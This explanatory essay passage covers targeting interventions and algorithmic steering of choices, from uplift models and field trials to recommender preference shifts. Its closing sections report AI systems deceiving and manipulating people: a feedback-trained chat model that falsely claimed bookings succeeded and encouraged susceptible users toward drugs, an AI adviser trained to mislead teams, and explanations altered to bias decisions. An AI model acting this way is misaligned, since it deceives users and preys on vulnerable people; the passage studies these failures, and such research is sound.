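To find out who had benefited most, Athey and colleagues used a causal forest. It consists of many causal trees, in this case 3,000, each grown on a different random sample of the students. A tree splits its students into groups, perhaps by age and then by grades, and chooses the splits that make the effect of the reminder differ most between groups. It stops before the groups get too small. To estimate the effect for a new student, the forest gives each student *i* in the trial a weight, *wᵢ*, according to how often the two land in the same group. It then compares weighted averages:

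τ̂(*x*) = (Σ *wᵢYᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* over treated students) − (Σ *wᵢYᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ* over control students)

The version they used does not use a student's own outcome to calculate that student's weight. Otherwise, the trees would tend to use splits that look good only by chance.

The estimated gains ranged from about 0 to 15 points in 2017 and from about 5 to 20 points in 2018. The researchers found no evidence that the reminders discouraged any group. Much of the variation depended on whether a student was still enrolled when the messages went out. Students who had dropped out gained less, and splitting students by enrolment alone separated high from low gains about as well as using the forest to split them into two groups of the same sizes. The forest also relied heavily on age, grades and the number of credits a student had attempted and earned.

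The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the college could have reminded only half of its students. Without reminders, 36.5% would have renewed on time. Picking half at random would have achieved half of the gain from reminding everyone. Picking the half with the highest estimates from the forest would have raised renewals to 41.2%, achieving 68% of the full gain (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%). Picking the half least likely to renew on their own would have raised renewals only to about 38.5%, achieving less than a third of the full gain, which is much worse than picking at random.

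The likely reason is that students who were far from renewing were also hard to persuade, while many who were close to renewing needed only a text message. The opposite rule, reminding the students *most* likely to renew, performed well, and beat the forest when the college could remind a large share of its students. Both rules use the same forecasts, and either might have seemed sensible before the trial, when the college could not have known which was right.

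#### Combining a forecast with a trial

The forest had a difficult job. Whether a student renews is fairly easy to predict, but differences in the effect of a reminder are small, and the noise in the data can hide them. Athey and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid. They predicted each student's baseline probability, *f*(*x*), with a flexible machine-learning model trained on the control group, then fitted a simple equation to the trial:

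log-odds of renewing = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *f*(*x*)) + β*T*

The hybrid model assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds. The worked example above makes the same assumption, which leads the model to prioritise students with intermediate chances. Reminding the half it ranked highest achieved about 75% of the full gain (confidence interval 67% to 84%). This interval overlaps with the forest's, so it is less certain that the hybrid outperforms the forest than that targeting students with the lowest chances fails.

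They also tried a richer hybrid that included the forest's estimates and used the data to set their weight. It did as well as the simple one or slightly worse. In simulations, the simple model was best when effects varied little, and its advantage grew when the researchers halved the number of students. When effects varied a lot, the forest was best, and the richer hybrid matched it. An organisation that does not know how much its effects vary could reasonably choose the richer hybrid, since it came close to the best method in both situations.

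Targeting had little practical benefit at CUNY, as the researchers acknowledge. Reminders cost very little and apparently did no harm, so the college could send them to everyone. Targeting would mainly spare some students messages that would hardly affect them. It is more useful when each contact is expensive or some people react badly, though fairness may also be a reason to put the people with the poorest prospects first.

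### Customers who leave because the company called

Both conditions are common when companies try to reduce churn (customers leaving). They usually predict which customers are at risk and send them an offer. Ascarza (2018) argued in *Retention Futility* that the customers at highest risk are not necessarily the best ones to target, and tested this with two field experiments. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up.

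The prize committee's statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* outlines the article's method. The company first tests its offer on a random sample of customers, with a control group. It then models how strongly each type of customer responds, and uses the model to choose which of the remaining customers get the offer. In the article's two experiments, choosing customers by their predicted response instead of their risk of leaving lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most at risk increased churn.

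An offer meant to keep customers can make some of them leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of those contacted left, compared with 6% of the control group. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the trial covered 65,000 people in South America, and the increase was largest among those whose phone use varied a lot. Ascarza's explanation is that the call made some customers notice how much they were spending and prompted others to look at what competitors charged.

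A model trained on customers nobody had called could not have predicted this reaction. The company would count the reaction as a failure, but a customer who found a better deal elsewhere may well have benefited. A trial measures the effect on the outcome its designer chose, and in this trial that was an outcome that mattered to the company.

### Good decisions from inaccurate estimates

These results might suggest that every organisation should estimate treatment effects as accurately as it can. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, disagree. An organisation that has to decide whether to nudge someone only needs to know whether the effect is above zero, or above the cost of the nudge. The best decision is to treat when τ(*x*) > 0 and not otherwise. If *a\** stands for this ideal rule and *â* for the rule the organisation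 actually uses, the right measure of failure is regret:

Regret(*â*) = E[*Y*(*a\**(*X*)) − *Y*(*â*(*X*))]

Regret is the average outcome under the best rule minus the average outcome under the rule in use. Suppose a college's reminder would raise a group's renewals by 2 points. One model estimates a gain of 10 points and another estimates a loss of 1. The first model is wrong by 8 points, but the college sends the reminder and its regret is zero. The second is more accurate by the usual measure, since it is wrong by only 3 points, but the college sends nothing and loses the 2-point gain.

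So a builder who can train a model to make good decisions, and not just to estimate effects, should consider doing so. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that the difference between the two approaches persisted in a test on Spotify playlists with more than half a billion observations, although one might expect that much data to remove it, since perfect estimates lead to perfect decisions.

They apply the same reasoning to confounded data. Suppose a shop has shown its adverts mainly to likely buyers, so its records exaggerate the effect on those people. If adverts also work best on likely buyers, the exaggeration leads the shop to choose people it should choose anyway. Ordinary records are also cheap and plentiful, so estimates from them vary less from sample to sample than estimates from a small, expensive trial. But a bias in the other direction can push an estimate to the wrong side of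 the threshold, and then more data only makes the shop more confident in a bad decision. The shop cannot tell from its records alone which of these has happened.

They also claim that an organisation may do better by predicting outcomes than by estimating effects. They tested this on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown or withheld adverts at random for almost 14 million users. One model, a causal tree, estimated the effect of the advert on purchases. The other predicted who would buy *without* seeing the advert, and was trained only on the 15% of users who had not been shown it. The second model was better at finding the people whom the advert would influence, even though the causal tree was trained on more than six times as much data.

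Fernández-Loría and Provost give three conditions under which predicting outcomes is a reasonable alternative:

- People's outcomes and treatment effects are correlated.
- Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, because data on one of the groups are scarce or the effects are small and noisy.
- The organisation only needs to rank people, for example to pick the top 10%.

One explanation for the Criteo result is the way log-odds convert to probabilities. Few people who see an online advert buy anything, so nearly everyone's chance of buying is far below 50%. In that range, the same increase in log-odds has more effect on people with a higher baseline. For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 1% chance by 0.6 percentage points and a 5% chance by 3 points. Ranking people by how likely they are to buy then also ranks them by how much the advert affects them.

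The phone company would be wrong to use the same arithmetic. Almost all of its customers were likely to stay, so it would end up contacting those most at risk of leaving. But the arithmetic is based on the assumption that a call pushes everybody in the same direction, and the company's call drove some people away. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves name customer retention as a field where predicting outcomes can work poorly.

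Their argument is therefore compatible with the CUNY results. The baseline forecast was useful there too, and the best-performing model consisted mostly of that forecast plus one number from the trial. But the forecast could not show the direction of the relationship, and a college that guessed it wrong would have done worse than chance. Fernández-Loría and Provost also want organisations to keep running experiments, mainly to evaluate their targeting rules. Evaluation usually requires far fewer participants than training an uplift model, so an organisation with too few to train one can often still check whether its targeting works.

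### Forecasts inside institutions

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in schools, courts, hospitals and welfare offices. It compares two rules for deciding whom to treat. The first selects people whose expected outcome without treatment, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], passes a threshold, and the second selects people whose expected treatment effect, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], does. The paper finds that most institutions use neither rule in practice. They train a model on all their past records, and the model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under whatever mix of treatment and no treatment people received.

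A forecast can depend on an existing intervention without anyone noticing. Imagine a college that has for years telephoned every part-time student about financial aid. Most of them renew, so a model trained on the records classes them as low risk. The college then stops calling, and renewals fall, because the forecast was accurate only while the calls continued. Liu and colleagues cite the opposite error in the courts, where models trained on data from before a reform can overestimate the risk that defendants pose. Model builders can reduce the problem by recording past interventions and predicting the outcome with and without them.

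Wisconsin has a system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school, but an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on their success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The two cases differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Georgia State combined its predictions with advice, and the trial measured the effect of both together.

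Even a good estimate of effects may not change what people do. In an earlier trial, researchers gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers mostly ignored it. Measuring only the quality of the recommendations would not have revealed this.

Helping the neediest first can be a legitimate aim in itself, and Liu and colleagues do not conclude that institutions should always target by effect. They argue that institutions should choose this aim openly and find out how much worse it makes the results, instead of adopting it by default because a risk score was available.

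### Choosing among many nudges

An organisation usually has to choose among several nudges as well as decide whom to treat, and this creates another way to overestimate an effect. Suppose a college tests 75 messages that have no effect on renewals, and chance alone moves each estimate up or down by about 2 points (its standard error). The message with the highest estimate will then appear, on average, to raise renewals by almost 5 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the option that ranks first among many probably got there partly by luck.

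Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, dealt with this problem in a large trial in the Indian state of Haryana, whose government wanted more parents to have their children immunised. They combined three approaches:

- Small incentives for parents, which were either low or high and either stayed level or rose over the course of vaccinations.
- Text reminders to 33% or 66% of the children's caregivers.
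- Local "ambassadors" who spread the word. The researchers either picked them at random or asked villagers to nominate them, for example as "information hubs", people who are good at passing on news.

Some of these, particularly the incentives, go further than a nudge in the strict sense. Counting the option of leaving each one out, there were 75 combinations to test in 915 villages. An even split would have given each combination about 12 villages, too few to measure most of the effects precisely.

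Their method reduces the number of options before estimating anything in detail. It first rewrites each combination as a series of steps, such as from texting no caregivers to texting 33% of them, and then from 33% to 66%. A statistical procedure called LASSO, which sets small and uncertain effects to zero, picks out the steps that make a difference. If going from 33% to 66% adds nothing, the method pools the two versions. It discards any combination that does no better than doing nothing. Only versions that differ in dose can be pooled, so an incentive is never merged with a text message just because their results look alike. The researchers then estimate the effects of the remaining options and correct the estimate for the best one for the winner's curse.

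For the number of measles vaccinations, this cut the 75 combinations to four. The best one used information hubs, text reminders and rising incentives, and after the correction it increased immunisations by 44% compared with the existing programme. Only the combination of information hubs and reminders without incentives got more immunisations per dollar than the existing programme, with an increase of 9.1%. The best policy therefore depends on whether a government wants to maximise immunisations or immunisations per dollar.

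None of the three approaches made the final list on its own. Information hubs worked when combined with reminders or incentives. If the government had tested each approach separately, it would probably have rejected all three.

The method assumes that an effect is either zero or large enough to detect, which may not suit nudges with many small effects. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing in stages when this assumption is implausible. Their trial selected one policy for a whole state. Finding the best message for each type of person takes even more data, because each additional type divides the sample further.

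#### When there is too little data for the best rule

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) covers what an organisation can still learn when its data are limited. The hardest task is to find the best possible rule for deciding whom to treat. It is easier to find a rule that beats both treating everyone and treating no one, and easier still to establish whether any such rule exists, without finding it.

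They prove that each task needs no more data than the harder one before it. Finding the best rule is strictly harder than finding an improvement, because the best rule has to be right even about groups on which the nudge has almost no effect. A rule that is only an improvement can be wrong about those groups, since mistakes there make little difference. They also prove that, for a natural class of methods, showing that a better rule exists can take less data than finding one. An organisation could therefore check whether a better rule exists before deciding whether a larger trial is worth paying for.

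This definition implies that when a nudge is free, a targeting rule can beat treating everyone only if the nudge harms somebody. The CUNY reminders showed no sign of harming any group, so on that evidence no rule would have produced more renewals than reminding every student. The phone company's calls increased departures overall, so the first alternative to consider was calling nobody. To improve on that, a targeting rule would have had to find customers whom the call persuaded to stay.

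### Checking a claimed effect

At CUNY in 2018, half of the students who received reminders renewed on time, but so did 38% of the control group. About three quarters of the reminded students who renewed would probably have done so anyway. Without a control group, a company selling the reminders could credit them with every renewal. Targeting makes this mistake easier, because a company that contacts only likely buyers can report high sales even if its messages change no one's decision.

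Even specialists can overlook the comparison with what people would have done anyway. As evidence that predicting outcomes can work, Fernández-Loría and Provost cite an estimate that 35% of purchases on Amazon come from its recommendations. But some of those customers would have found the same product by searching for it, so the share of purchases that the recommendations caused could be much lower.

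A control group also lets an analyst test a targeting rule without running a new trial. Using data from an existing randomised trial, the analyst identifies the people the rule would have chosen, then looks at the outcomes of those who happened to get the nudge. For everyone else, the analyst looks at those who happened not to get it. If the rule chooses half of the students, 55% of the chosen ones renewed with a reminder, and 30% of the others renewed without one, the rule would have produced a renewal rate of 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 30% = 42.5%. The analyst can calculate the same figure for reminding a random half, the students least likely to renew, or everybody. The rule has no value as targeting if it does no better than reminding a random half.

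Like a choice model, the rule must be tested on people whose data were not used to build it. Even when the true effect is the same for everyone, a causal forest will find groups whose effects appear to differ, because it searches for differences and some arise by chance. To guard against this, Athey and colleagues divided the students into ten parts, built the rule on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. The result shows how well the rule would work for other students from the same population, but not how well it would work in another year. The average effect at CUNY almost doubled between 2017 and 2018, so a rule that worked in one year needs checking in the next.

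It also matters whether the predicted effects are calibrated, meaning that their size is right. Nobody can check this for one student, only for groups. Athey and colleagues sorted students into four groups by predicted effect, then compared treated and control students within each. Groups with higher predictions generally gained more. But in 2017, with predictions based on what the college knew before the semester, the group with the second-highest predictions gained slightly more than the top group, though the difference could have been due to chance.

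They also calculated a calibration slope, which would be 1 if differences between predicted effects were accurate and 0 if they were pure noise. It was between 0.55 and 0.79. With a slope of 0.75, two groups whose predicted gains differ by 10 points would actually differ by about 7.5. This exaggeration hardly matters to a college that only ranks its students. But a company that compares the predicted gain with the cost of each gift or phone call could spend money on customers who are not worth it or pass over some who are.

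## Letting an algorithm search for the intervention

The trial in Haryana compared 75 combinations the researchers had listed in advance. Many interventions allow far more possibilities because they consist of a long series of small decisions. An app that decides each day for 100 days whether to send a reminder has 2¹⁰⁰ possible schedules, a number with 31 digits. No trial could compare them all, so some researchers and companies let an algorithm search for a good one.

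The algorithm can test interventions on a model of people's choices or on live users. A model is cheap to run and can simulate as many choices as the search needs, but its predictions can be wrong for interventions nobody has tried. Live users give real responses, but any harm from failed attempts falls on them. Testing on live users also requires a measure of success that can be recorded quickly, often clicks.

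### Searching against a model

With a logit model, the search takes only simple arithmetic. In the earlier delivery example, 31% of customers choose express, which costs £4 and takes one day. Each pound off the price adds 0.5 to the value of express, and each day saved adds 0.3. A £1 discount would raise the share choosing express to 43%, and same-day delivery at the old price would raise it to 38%. If the shop can afford only one of these changes, the discount is the better choice under this model.

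*Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024) extends this idea to more complicated choice models. Its model's predictions change smoothly with the inputs, so a computer can repeatedly find the small change that does most to move a person towards another option. Together, these changes form an "optimal intervention path" from one choice to another. But the path is optimal only for the model, and a real person may not follow it.

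Dan and Loewenstein (2019) named the general approach "choice engineering" in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Choice engineers use quantitative models to shape people's choices, whereas choice architects use qualitative principles, such as that first impressions count. Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to find out which works better.

In the competition's task, a participant chooses 100 times between two buttons, and some choices earn a small reward. The designer decides when each button will give a reward, and wants people to press one button, the target, as often as possible. Each button must carry exactly 25 rewards, so the designer can't put more rewards on the target. But participants see only the result of the button they press, so they don't notice a reward on the other button. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards.

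Dan and Loewenstein first tried the task on a simulated Q-learning player (see the section on choice models). An architect's schedule, which put the target's rewards at the start and the other button's at the end, led the player to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and an algorithm that adjusted the rewards after every choice raised it to 70%. When they optimised for a different psychological model instead, the same player chose the target 53% of the time with the fixed schedule and 52% with the adjustable one, both lower than with the architect's rule of thumb.

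### An algorithm that steered real people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration with human participants. For the button task, they worked in three steps:

1. They trained a recurrent network on the choices of 484 people who had already done the task. They called this network the learner model.
2. They froze the learner model and trained a second algorithm against it by reinforcement learning. On each turn, this steering algorithm decided whether each button would pay, and it scored a point whenever the learner model chose the target. The limit of 25 rewards per button still applied.
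3. They let the steering algorithm set the rewards for 157 new people. The learner model now followed each person's choices and passed a running summary of them to the steering algorithm.

People chose the target 70% of the time, although both buttons had the same number of rewards. In simulation, the learner model had chosen it 76.4% of the time. The steering algorithm tended to place the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to press the target, and the other button's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to press that button, so people usually found more of the target's rewards.

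Accurate data on people made a large difference. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering algorithm against Q-learning players, and it led those players to the target 73.4% of the time. Against the learner model trained on human choices, the same algorithm succeeded only 58.1% of the time.

Their second task tested self-control. People saw a symbol on each of 350 turns. They had to press the space bar for the common symbol and hold back for the rare one, which appeared on 10% of turns. The algorithm could change only the order of the symbols. People made 9.5 errors on average with a random order and 11.7 with the algorithm's order. The algorithm put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but still spread them out. It received no information about the person playing, so the intervention was generic.

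The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor received 20 units of money and could pass some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the trustee chose how much to return. People played the investor and an algorithm played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the algorithm to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

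The profit-seeking version repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than either the fairness-seeking version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fairness-seeking version left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did. If a person invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20. The researchers trained both versions against the same learner model, so the difference in how fairly they treated people came entirely from the goals the researchers had set.

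### Why the search worked, and when it fails

These searches worked largely because the training data already varied what the algorithm would control. For the trust game, 232 people played against a trustee that repaid at random, so the learner model could learn how people respond to generous and mean repayments in any round. Records of games between humans would have been less useful because human trustees may repay friendly investors more, which would confound the data.

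A search can still go wrong if it considers interventions outside the range of the data. Suppose an app has never sent more than one reminder a day. A model trained on its records may predict that two reminders work better than one and that ten work better still. The search will then choose ten, even if that many would make users delete the app. Researchers call this extrapolation error. Searching makes it more likely because it picks the option with the best prediction, and some of the best predictions are mistakes. The winner's curse works in a similar way when a trial compares many messages.

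In the logs, extrapolation error appears as a gap between the success the model predicted and the success the organisation got. The gap may grow as the search continues. An organisation can also look for signs of this error before launch by checking whether the search has chosen settings, such as the number of messages a day, that lie outside the range in the earlier records. In the button task, people chose the target about 6 percentage points less often than the learner model had. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, but extrapolation error could also explain some of the gap.

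They kept their networks small to reduce the problem. They also propose designing experiments in a cycle, in which researchers try the algorithm's choice on people, add the results to the training data, retrain the model and search again. They expect this to produce the desired behaviour in many cases but have not shown that it does. An organisation can limit the search to settings it has already tried, and keep a control group to measure the effect on people as well as on the model.

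### A hunch against the models

RaCaS, a program described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), steered people more than any other entry in the competition. Its designers based it on a hunch that people like patterns, not on a quantitative model of learning. It rewarded presses of the target button at regular intervals for as long as the person kept pressing it, and broke the pattern when the person tried the other button. People chose the target 69.8% of the time.

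Another team won the separate contest for schedules fixed in advance. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by the winners of the other contest, reports that their own best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule's result.

RaCaS and Dezfouli and colleagues' steering algorithm therefore had almost the same effect, though on different participants. A search is most useful when the designer has plenty of data and no good idea of what will work. A designer with a good idea can turn it into a program directly and can more easily explain why the program works.

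The pattern did not benefit the participants, who earned about 25 rewards each with RaCaS, no more than they would have got by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the buttons earned 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. A company that logged only which button people pressed would see a great success, and would have to record the rewards people earned as well to notice that they had not benefited.

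It is unclear how far such results carry over to ordinary life. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations and contrast it with a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. But their participants were choosing between two meaningless buttons with one cent at stake, and everything they knew about the buttons came from the algorithm, whereas someone choosing a pension can ask a friend or read a newspaper.

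### Changing the explanation instead of the reward

Many organisations have more control over what people read than over what they earn. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin searched for explanations that would lead people to a target decision. Each participant judged 15 cases with advice from an AI system. The four tasks were guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000, guessing whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Each recommendation came with an explanation that showed how much each fact or word had contributed to it.

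For each task, Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people and trained a small network to predict those decisions. They hid or exaggerated certain contributions in the explanations that some of these people saw, so here too the data included variation in what the search would change. The networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

A computer then adjusted the numbers in each explanation until the network predicted the decision that Li and Yin wanted. The explanation as a whole still had to support the AI's recommendation. But the search started from random numbers and did not use the AI, so the resulting explanation did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation.

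Li and Yin first set the search a harmful goal, such as getting people in the income task to judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often people wrongly judged men and women to have high incomes. In three of the four tasks, decisions were significantly less fair on at least one such measure than with standard explanations. In the fourth task, which involved toxic text, the difference was only borderline significant.

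They then set a helpful goal of making people accept the AI's advice when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. Accuracy improved in every task except toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

In both experiments, people found the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, so satisfaction surveys and complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. Comparing error rates between groups in a log of decisions would reveal the harmful version. An auditor could catch either version by recalculating explanations from the AI and comparing them with the ones people saw. The helpful version still misled people about the AI's reasons, which matters for the later question of whether such steering is manipulation.

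The same approach also works on groups. *Learning to Lie* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an AI adviser against models of how much a team relies on the adviser's recommendations.

### Learning from live users

Searching on live users avoids much of the extrapolation problem, because every result comes from a real person. One simple method is to start with several versions and gradually give more people the ones that are doing well. The organisers of the choice engineering competition used one such method, successive rejects, to find the best entries without testing the weak ones on thousands of people.

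A contextual bandit goes further by learning which version works in which circumstances. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the money between trying them out and playing the one that has paid best so far. The "context" is the information available to the algorithm when it selects a version.

A health app that encourages walking could use such an algorithm. Several times a day, the app records the context *x* (the weather, the hour and how far the user has walked) and takes an action *a* (sending message A, message B or nothing). The reward *r* is 1 if the user walks for ten minutes within the next hour and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has to estimate E[*r* | *x*, *a*], the average reward for each action in each context, while collecting as many rewards as it can.

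One common method, Thompson sampling, draws a random success rate for each action from the range of rates that fit its record, then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose that on dry evenings message A has worked 12 times out of 20 and message B 3 times out of 5. Both have succeeded 60% of the time, but B has been tried fewer times, so its draws vary more. If the app has to send one of the two, it will choose B a little under half the time, often enough to learn more about it. If B's record falls to 4 out of 20, the app will choose it less than 1% of the time.

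Because the app chooses messages partly at random, it can measure their effects as a randomised trial would. But its options must include sending nothing, to provide a control group.

The choice of reward is another weak point. If a message prompts a user to take her usual evening walk an hour early, the app counts a success even though she has walked no further. A bandit also treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for how today's message affects her response next week. The fitness reminders that Kaptein and van Halteren studied became less effective as people received more of them. When this happens, the logs may show a steady success rate per message while total steps stay flat and more users switch off notifications. To detect the problem, the app can send no messages to a small random group for months and compare that group's total steps with everyone else's.

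A bandit can also stop learning too early. If it rarely sends message B by the end of summer, it may not detect that B works better in winter. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for each action, such as 5%. They should also record the probability each action had when the app took it. As with data from a randomised trial, an analyst can then test a different rule using the occasions when the app's action matched that rule, weighting each result by 1/*p*, where *p* is the recorded probability.

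### When clicks misstate what people want

Recommender systems face a similar problem, but with thousands of possible videos or posts instead of two messages. Companies usually train them on engagement (clicks, likes and viewing time). This assumes that people choose what they want, so a longer visit is better.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this with a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has finished it, when the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a thoughtful side, which judges whether the visit is worthwhile. The thoughtful side decides whether to start a visit, but it can end one only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive side.

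Four numbers describe a visit. *v* is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the user stays interested with probability *q*. The last number, *p*, is the probability that an item tempts the user on to the next one regardless, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The expected number of items in a visit is

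E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the net benefit to the user is

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user is interested. The second covers the time after that, when the user gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each one. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table starts from a site with no moreish content, where *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. It shows what happens when the site either holds people's interest for longer or makes its content more moreish.

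| Version of the site | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting (*q* = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.80) | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (*p* = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more again (*p* = 0.85) | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The second and third versions look identical in a log of visit lengths, but users benefit seven times as much from one as from the other. If the company keeps increasing moreishness because it seems to be working, visits get longer until people suddenly leave for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest visits gives users no benefit.

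Moreish content is not always bad. If it is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge, so a company cannot simply ban whatever people find hard to put down. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it measures happiness by the length of a visit.

The model is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens on real sites. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. One would expect this if part of the time people spend there does them little good.

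The main safeguard is to collect evidence besides engagement. A company can ask a small random sample of users whether their last visit was worth the time, then check whether the changes that lengthen visits also improve the answers. It can also track how often people come back separately from how long they stay, since in the model the thoughtful side decides whether to come back and the impulsive side can prolong the visit. Features such as autoplay need particular care because they make it easier to carry on without deciding to.

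### When the system gains by changing what people want

In Kleinberg's model, users' preferences stay fixed. A recommender can also cause a preference shift, a lasting change in what a person wants. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because the site has more content for them or because people with those tastes click more predictably. An algorithm that maximises engagement over many visits can therefore get more engagement by moving people towards the easier tastes, even if nobody intended it to.

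In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this by simulating 1,000 users who started with similar tastes. The simulation made users' choices more predictable when their tastes fell in certain regions. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. A second used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement, and it moved most users' tastes into a single region far from where they had started. The short-term recommender had a similar but weaker effect.

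To judge the shifts, the researchers scored the items people chose against three sets of tastes: those people had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The researchers called this last kind of change "natural" preference shifts. They also trained a third recommender to score well on all three, which penalises it for moving people away from their original or natural tastes.

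| Total value of chosen items, judged by | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender clearly produced the most engagement, which is the figure companies usually watch. But judged by people's initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty largely solved this problem, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

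A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate them from ordinary records of what users saw and chose. They trained a model on these records, then used it both to train recommenders and to score them on the sum of the three standards. The model scored the penalised recommender at 15.2, close to the true 15.5, and the unpenalised one at 7.2, more than double the true 3.4. It ranked them correctly, but its estimate was least accurate for the recommender that most needed checking, probably because that recommender had taken users furthest from anything in the records.

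The researchers set up the simulation so that changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's results, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have. People's tastes also change for good reasons, so a penalty that keeps everyone close to their natural path may deprive someone of a new interest they would have been glad to find.

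A harmful shift in users' tastes looks like success in a company's logs, because engagement rises and users become easier to predict. A possible warning sign is that people who started with different tastes come to choose the same things. To find out whether the recommender is responsible, the company can give a small group of users random recommendations for a time and compare how their choices and other users' choices change. Optimising only for the short term reduces the incentive to shift people's tastes but, as the simulation showed, does not prevent such shifts.

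### Chat models that single out susceptible users

A chat model can also learn from its users, most simply from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its replies. These ratings are free, plentiful and closely tied to customer satisfaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from training on them.

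The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers never asked the model to deceive anyone. After each round of conversations, they trained it to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it agreed, so the model learned to encourage them.

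Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

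The average rating explains why so small a group has this effect:

average = 0.98 × (rating from other users) + 0.02 × (rating from susceptible users)

If the model had to give everyone the same reply, pleasing the 2% would annoy the 98% and lower the average. But it can adapt each reply to the information it has about the user, so it can please the 2% without annoying the 98%, which raises the average. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the majority's good judgement would otherwise give.

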